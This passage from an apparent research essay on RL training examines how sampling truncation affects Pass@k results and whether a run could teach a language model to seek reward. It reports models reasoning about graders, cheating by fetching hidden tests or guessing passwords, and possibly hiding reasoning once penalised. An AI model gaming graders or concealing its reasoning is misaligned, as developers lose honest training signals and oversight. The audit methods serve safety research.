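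On one of their puzzles, a task about dice, ProRL improved greatly on the base model without solving any problem the base model couldn't. On a single attempt, the base model solved none of the problems and ProRL solved 18 percent. Within 8 attempts, the base model solved 2 percent and ProRL solved 92 percent. But the base model solved all of them with 8,192 attempts, so a test that stopped at 8 would have suggested that it could hardly do the task.

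The losses are harder to explain than the gains. Under the idealized update from the start of this section, Pass@k can never fall, because the probability of every correct response rises by the same factor. Real training uses only the solutions it samples, and it updates weights shared across many prompts. Both can make rare solutions less likely. Wu and colleagues followed a DAPO run in which Pass@256 on an Olympiad benchmark fell from 88.0 to 79.7 percent over 300 steps. The number of questions lost grew from 22 at step 30 to 61 at the end.

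Work from 2026 makes a strict ceiling look unlikely, while confirming that most gains fall below it:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 grade-school problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved every one of them within 64 samples. Longer training did add a modest improvement in reasoning.
- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems with no successes in 256 base-model attempts became solvable during ordinary training. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised Pass@256 above the base model's level. The paper blames the usual decline on continued training on problems the model can already solve.
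- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a checkpoint from pretraining and improved both Pass@1 and Pass@32. It suggests that training mainly sharpens a model that has already studied solutions to the same questions.
- SCOPE-RL, the method of Wang and colleagues that keeps entropy near a target, beat both the base model and GRPO at Pass@1024 on AIME 2024 and 2025.

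Training can also introduce a behavior from outside the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised Pass@256 above the base model's level by giving the model a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond its limit, then using reinforcement learning to consolidate what it had learned. A cut behavior could return the same way, since a teacher's text doesn't have to pass through the model's own truncation rule.

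All these results depend on what counts as new. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its samples and got every one wrong. This excludes gains that come only from finishing in time, but a base model that solves a problem once in ten attempts on average would still fail all eight 43 percent of the time. Thousands of attempts can lead to the opposite error, where a lucky guess is taken as evidence that the base model could already solve the problem. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that a model can eventually guess the answer if there are few possible answers. The paper uses Pass@k as a practical measure of what a model can solve but does not equate it with support.

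### Truncation in the tests themselves

Much of this debate relies on truncated samples. Yue and colleagues, Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues all evaluated models at T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95. In the running example, those settings leave only A. A base model that needed B to solve a problem would fail in all 8,192 attempts, although untruncated sampling at T = 1 during training would produce B about 6 times in 100. Some problems that a base model seems unable to solve may therefore be solvable with different sampling settings.

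The same settings can make training appear to remove more than it does. Suppose a base model gives one token a probability of 0.80 and another 0.20, and training changes these to 0.90 and 0.10. At T = 0.6, the second token's probability falls from 0.09 to 0.025. Top-p 0.95 keeps the token before training and cuts it afterward, so solutions that depend on it can no longer appear in the test, however large k is. At T = 1, the trained model would still use that token in about one of every ten samples.

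Yue and colleagues tested part of this explanation. They raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's at T = 0.6. Its Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the gap. Raising the temperature lets top-p keep more tokens, but it doesn't turn truncation off. *Sparse but Critical* sampled its AIME responses at T = 1 with top-p 0.7. When it repeated its comparison of the distributions without truncation, it again found that most positions had barely changed.

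Yue and colleagues sampled the training rollouts for their own models at T = 1.0, and *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's report on the recipe behind ProRL, gives a rollout temperature of 1.2 and lists no top-p. A token that truncation excluded from their evaluations may therefore have appeared in training and earned rewards. An evaluator would have to sample the base and trained models without truncation, at the training temperature, to find out whether training removed a solution or only pushed it below the cutoff.

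## Judging whether a run could have taught a model to seek reward

One worry in AI alignment is that reinforcement learning will teach a model to please its grader rather than pursue what its developers intend, so that it behaves well only where it expects grading. Truncation can keep a behavior out of the rollouts, so someone who knows a run's sampler settings might hope to show that the run couldn't have taught the model to do this.

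*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Reward hacking means scoring well in an unintended way, and it can come from a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, rather than from reward-seeking. Grader awareness means that a model's text or internal state refers to a grader, even if the model then ignores the grader.

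### An argument from rarity

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce agents that want reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to a rewarded action. For example, if computations about trash lead an agent to put trash in a can and it earns reward, training strengthens those computations. In Turner's view, an agent would most directly become reward-seeking if it already made some decisions for the sake of reward and training reinforced them.

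The essay covers policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records that the writer Gwern disagreed and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Adding truncation to Turner's point gives an argument that a particular run was safe:

1. Training directly reinforces only behavior that the sampler produces.
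2. Reasoning aimed at reward is rare before training.
3. Truncation removes rare continuations.
4. Therefore, a run with truncation can't have taught the model to seek reward.

### Reward-seeking that never appears in the text

The first premise is true of tokens, but reward-seeking is a way of choosing tokens, and those tokens can be ordinary. A model might write a likely comment in its code because an internal computation predicts that the grader will approve. Top-p can't exclude that computation, because the comment is probable anyway.

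Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a search for such computations in a version of the model. Anthropic took 50 random tokens from each coding episode and used a second network to translate the model's internal activations at those tokens into words. The translations revealed far more grader awareness than a monitor found in the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations of grading, the model declared less often that it was following instructions and earned less reward for graded behaviors.

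So a computation that seldom appeared in the text affected both the text and the reward. The effects were mostly on style, the translations can be wrong, and the version tested differed from the released model. Still, given this finding, we can't conclude that training never reinforced reasoning about reward just because the sampler never produced it.

Turner also acknowledged that training could link a prediction of reward to an action that the prediction hadn't caused, and so create a new motive. Updates in one context can also change behavior in others, as the previous section explained. Training could therefore strengthen a tendency to seek reward even if no sample contains reasoning aimed at reward. If such reasoning does occur in the samples and scores well, training can strengthen it directly.

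### How often models reason about graders

Whether the second premise holds depends heavily on the task and the stage of training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) followed the company's o3 model through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model was given. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers the training episodes themselves, counting only those whose prompts didn't mention a grader.

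| Model and setting | What the developers counted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 checkpoints, alignment tests | Text about being in an alignment test | 2% early, 20.6% late | OpenAI |
| Mythos 5.1, long agentic coding episodes | Text about a grader | Over half from the start, then roughly flat | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.1, alignment-related training | Text about a grader | About 5% at the end | Anthropic |
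| Recent internal Codex traffic | Confirmed metagaming | About 0.01% of conversations | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT traffic | Confirmed metagaming | About 0.03% of model turns | OpenAI |

These rates use different definitions and can't be ranked against each other. But for long coding episodes, the premise was false from early in the Mythos 5.1 run. (Anthropic's first data point pools the first sixth of training, so it doesn't give the rate at the starting checkpoint.)

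The premise is also doubtful for any stage that follows earlier reinforcement learning. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* says that a model may already be able to explore strategies for gaming alignment training by the time that training begins. When OpenAI tested models on an impossible coding task, 62.1 percent of responses from the late o3 checkpoint, before alignment training, contained metagaming, compared with 58.3 percent from the deployed model.

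It is much rarer for a model to act on such reasoning and earn reward for doing so. On a large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06 percent of episodes, where cheating means obtaining answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. At that rate, a run of 500,000 episodes would still include about 300 in which cheating was rewarded.

Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking more directly. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. In the other set, these preferences are swapped. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two copies use the style. This gap tended to grow across o3's checkpoints, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed comparatively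 flat and near zero. As a check, the team tested a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to reward-hack. Its gap on one style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

### Why a rare start slows learning

*Physics of RL* (2026) gives a toy model of how a rare way of reasoning spreads. If a fraction p of rollouts reason about reward and earn R₁ on average, while the rest earn R₀, the expected reward is

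p × R₁ + (1 − p) × R₀

The derivative of expected reward with respect to the log-odds of p is p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀), which measures how strongly gradient ascent reinforces this kind of reasoning. For the same reward gap, reinforcement at p = 0.0001 is about a hundredth as strong as at p = 0.01. Meanwhile, the model gets better at the task by ordinary means, which can close the gap between R₁ and R₀ before the rare reasoning becomes common.

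If truncation removes reward-seeking reasoning from one environment, training there can't reinforce it, but training in other environments still can. In the toy model, reward-seeking can win out over task-specific skills if it earns more reward at first and transfers better between environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the environments must be for this to happen. *Physics of RL* warns against trusting the toy model's details, and nobody has measured these transfer rates in a large run.

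In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) likewise argue that training strengthens motives useful in many environments more than it strengthens narrow habits. They also think that many current models finish training without certain profitable reward hacks because the models never explored those hacks. This is the strongest reason to think a sampler's limits could affect what a model learns.

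### A common behavior can start with a rare token

The third premise is mistaken because the frequency of a behavior can differ greatly from the probability of the token that begins it. Suppose that 2 percent of 1,000-token rollouts contain reasoning about a grader. If this reasoning always begins at one kind of position, which a fifth of rollouts reach, its first token has a probability of 0.10 there, and top-p 0.95 can't cut it. If the reasoning is equally likely to begin anywhere, the tokens that could begin it have a probability of about 0.00002 at each position, and top-p 0.95 would cut them almost everywhere.

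A rate measured in training rollouts already includes the sampler's effect. Anthropic's counts therefore show that the Mythos 5.1 run could sample reasoning about graders, whatever its truncation settings. A calculation is needed when the training rollouts are missing, or when someone wants to predict what a run will sample.

### Auditing a run for one behavior

1. Define the behavior narrowly enough that two readers would agree on most cases. One possible definition is that the model gives a grader's likely preference as its reason for a choice, on a task whose prompt mentions no grader. Decide whether other aims count too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) treats reward-seeking as one of several related motives, and a model that wants developers to deploy it may never mention reward.
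2. Collect examples and mark the entry token in each. A keyword search isn't enough, because late o3 checkpoints increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for outside oversight.
3. Sample the starting checkpoint on the run's own prompts, once without truncation and once with the settings that the sampler really applied. Count the cases in each set.
4. Score written examples as well, as described earlier, to cover routes that the samples missed. Try close variants before ruling a route out.
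5. For each surviving route, multiply three numbers: the share of rollouts that reach the context, the sampler's probability for the entry token, and the share of continuations that go on to show the behavior. Add up the results over separate routes.
6. Multiply by the number of rollouts, keeping different kinds of prompt separate.
7. Repeat at later checkpoints, with the closest spacing early in the run.

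### Estimating very small probabilities

Counting samples is a practical way to estimate a behavior's probability only if the behavior is fairly common. An estimate accurate to about 10 percent needs roughly 100 occurrences, which means about 100 million rollouts for a behavior with a probability of one in a million. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that a count of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

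Importance sampling, described earlier, can require far fewer samples when they are drawn from an altered model that shows the behavior more often. Suppose the altered model gives token E of the running example a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.002. Each draw of E is then given a weight of 0.002/0.2, or 0.01. Since E appears in a fifth of the draws, the average is 0.002, which is E's probability under the original model.

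Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make harmful answers more likely by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. They estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting. In one variant, the altered model writes only the first tokens and the original model writes the rest, so the correction factors don't multiply over a long response.

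The support condition applies here too, so an auditor should leave the altered model's truncation off. The same samples can then be used for two estimates. Weighting each response by its full-vocabulary probability estimates how often the model would show the behavior without truncation. Weighting it by its probability under the run's sampler, which is zero if that sampler would have cut any of its tokens, estimates how often training would have sampled the behavior. For the second estimate on long responses, the run's own sampler must write everything after the altered opening, because otherwise nearly every sample would contain a cut token and get zero weight.

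*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes the model's weights instead and needs no initial examples of the behavior. They tested it on events as rare as one in a billion, using models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than one in 10 million, each estimate for the smaller model used 128 samples after training, and 95 percent of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value. An expected count of 20 could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 320. If the altered model rarely takes one of the routes to a behavior, the estimate will usually be too low, which in an audit makes a run look safer than it was.

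A third approach breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does this for rare inputs by multiplying the conditional probabilities of reaching successively higher scores. If each of six steps has a probability of 1 in 10, the whole chain has a probability of one in a million, but each step is easy to measure.

The probability of a behavior also varies widely between prompts. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts the risk of a behavior over a much larger number of queries by using the prompts most likely to elicit it. An auditor who samples only a small share of the training prompts could use the same approach to judge whether the others might elicit the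 behavior.

### A worked example

Suppose a coding run sampled 500,000 rollouts at T = 1 and top-p 0.95 with mask replay, and the finished model chooses code to suit an imagined grader. All the figures here are invented. An auditor wants to know whether the run could have taught the model to do this by rewarding written reasoning about graders.

The auditor draws 20,000 untruncated rollouts from the starting checkpoint and confirms 24 cases, or 1 in 833. Another 20,000 rollouts with the run's sampler contain none. The run could still have produced some, because finding none in 20,000 is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5 in 10,000, or 75 cases over the whole run.

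Top-p 0.95 would have cut the entry token in 22 of the 24 cases. In the other two, the model wrote about "hidden" tests after its first fix failed. At that point "hidden" had a probability of 0.02 and the tokens ranked above it totaled 0.94, so the sampler would have kept it and drawn it with probability 0.02/0.96, or about 0.021.

Further sampling with the run's settings shows that 2 percent of rollouts reach such a context. When the auditor forces the word "hidden" there and lets the run's sampler continue, 1 continuation in 10 shows the behavior. The rate is

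0.02 × 0.021 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 24,000. At that rate, 20,000 rollouts would contain no cases 43 percent of the time, which fits the auditor's zero. If the policy never changed, the run would sample about 21 cases.

The policy changes during training. At a checkpoint saved after 100,000 rollouts, the tokens ranked above "hidden" have a total probability of 0.955, so the sampler cuts "hidden" there and at every later checkpoint. This makes the expected number of cases about 4, with a 98 percent chance of at least one.

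Suppose these rollouts succeed 60 percent of the time and ordinary ones 30 percent. With a standard deviation of 0.46, their average advantage is about +0.65, so four of them push "hidden" up by a total of about 2.6 step sizes. Raising its probability from 0.02 to 0.5 would mean raising its log-odds by 3.9, and a real step size is far below 1. The run almost certainly sampled the behavior but is very unlikely to have made it common by rewarding this route.

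Several errors could overturn that verdict:

- The sampler may not have truncated at all. The run would then have started at 1 case in 833, or about 600 in 500,000 rollouts.
- A few prompts may have had a much higher rate. If 0.1 percent of prompts produced the behavior in 5 percent of truncated rollouts, the run would have sampled 25 cases from them, and the auditor's 20,000 rollouts would have missed them all 37 percent of the time.
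- The route may have reopened between two checkpoints, or the judge may have missed cases with unfamiliar wording.
- The model may have learned from unwritten reasoning, or from rewards for a related habit in other contexts. The audit of written reasoning doesn't cover either.

If the run's rollouts were saved, searching them gives better evidence than any of these estimates, but it won't reveal the motive behind ordinary-looking text. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different behavior in deployment, depending on what motivated it. Running the grader-gap test on saved checkpoints could show when the tendency to seek reward grew.

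### Truncation as a safeguard

In the worked example, top-p 0.95 reduced the starting rate of a bad behavior that earns reward by a factor of 29. If the scorer can't detect an exploit, keeping it out of the rollouts prevents training from reinforcing it. But truncation also removes rare good reasoning, and it doesn't remove exploits that begin with common tokens.

Truncation also prevents penalties. An untruncated run would have sampled about 600 cases at the starting rate, and a scorer that gave them low scores could have made them rarer. Whether truncation helps depends on whether the behavior scores better than its alternatives. Suppose exploits succeed 60 percent of the time, the alternatives succeed 30 percent of the time, and a reviewer gives zero to every exploit it catches. Catching half of the successful exploits brings the two rates level. Untruncated training discourages the behavior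 if the reviewer catches more than half, and encourages it if the reviewer catches fewer, in which case truncation offers some protection.

Before a run, an auditor can estimate whether it could teach a model to seek reward by forcing the entry token and scoring the continuations. OpenAI warns that penalizing a model's written reasoning during training may teach it to avoid detection. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 percent at the late checkpoint to 2.7 percent at deployment, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned better reasons or had stopped writing down the old ones.

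Repairing the tasks addresses the problem more directly. During the Mythos 5.1 run, Anthropic noticed that some computer-use tasks showed a login screen without supplying a password, which rewarded the model for guessing one. An audit flagged about half of the computer-use environments for rewarding hacks or leaving them accessible, and Anthropic temporarily removed those environments from future runs.

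### When users choose a different sampler

Whoever runs the finished model can restore a token that truncation removed by turning truncation off or, with some samplers, by raising the temperature. If the rates in the worked example were the same at the end of training, a million responses would contain about 42 cases at top-p 0.95 and about 1,200 without truncation.

Angell and colleagues show how much of a model's behavior a narrow sampler can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, taking first the greedy response and then 10,000 samples at T = 1.

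| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The comparison changes both the sampler and the number of attempts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. It also doesn't test truncated training. The OpenAI and Højmark studies don't test truncation as a safeguard either, because they tracked reasoning about graders across checkpoints without varying the training sampler.

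A direct test would train copies of one checkpoint on the same tasks, some with top-p 0.95 and mask replay and others without truncation. In each group, some copies would train with a scorer that rewards a known exploit and others with a scorer that penalizes it. Sampling every finished model without truncation would show whether truncation had prevented the model from learning the exploit or had only preserved the exploit at its original rate. Until someone runs such a test, developers who train with truncation should also test the finished model without it, at the highest temperature users can set.
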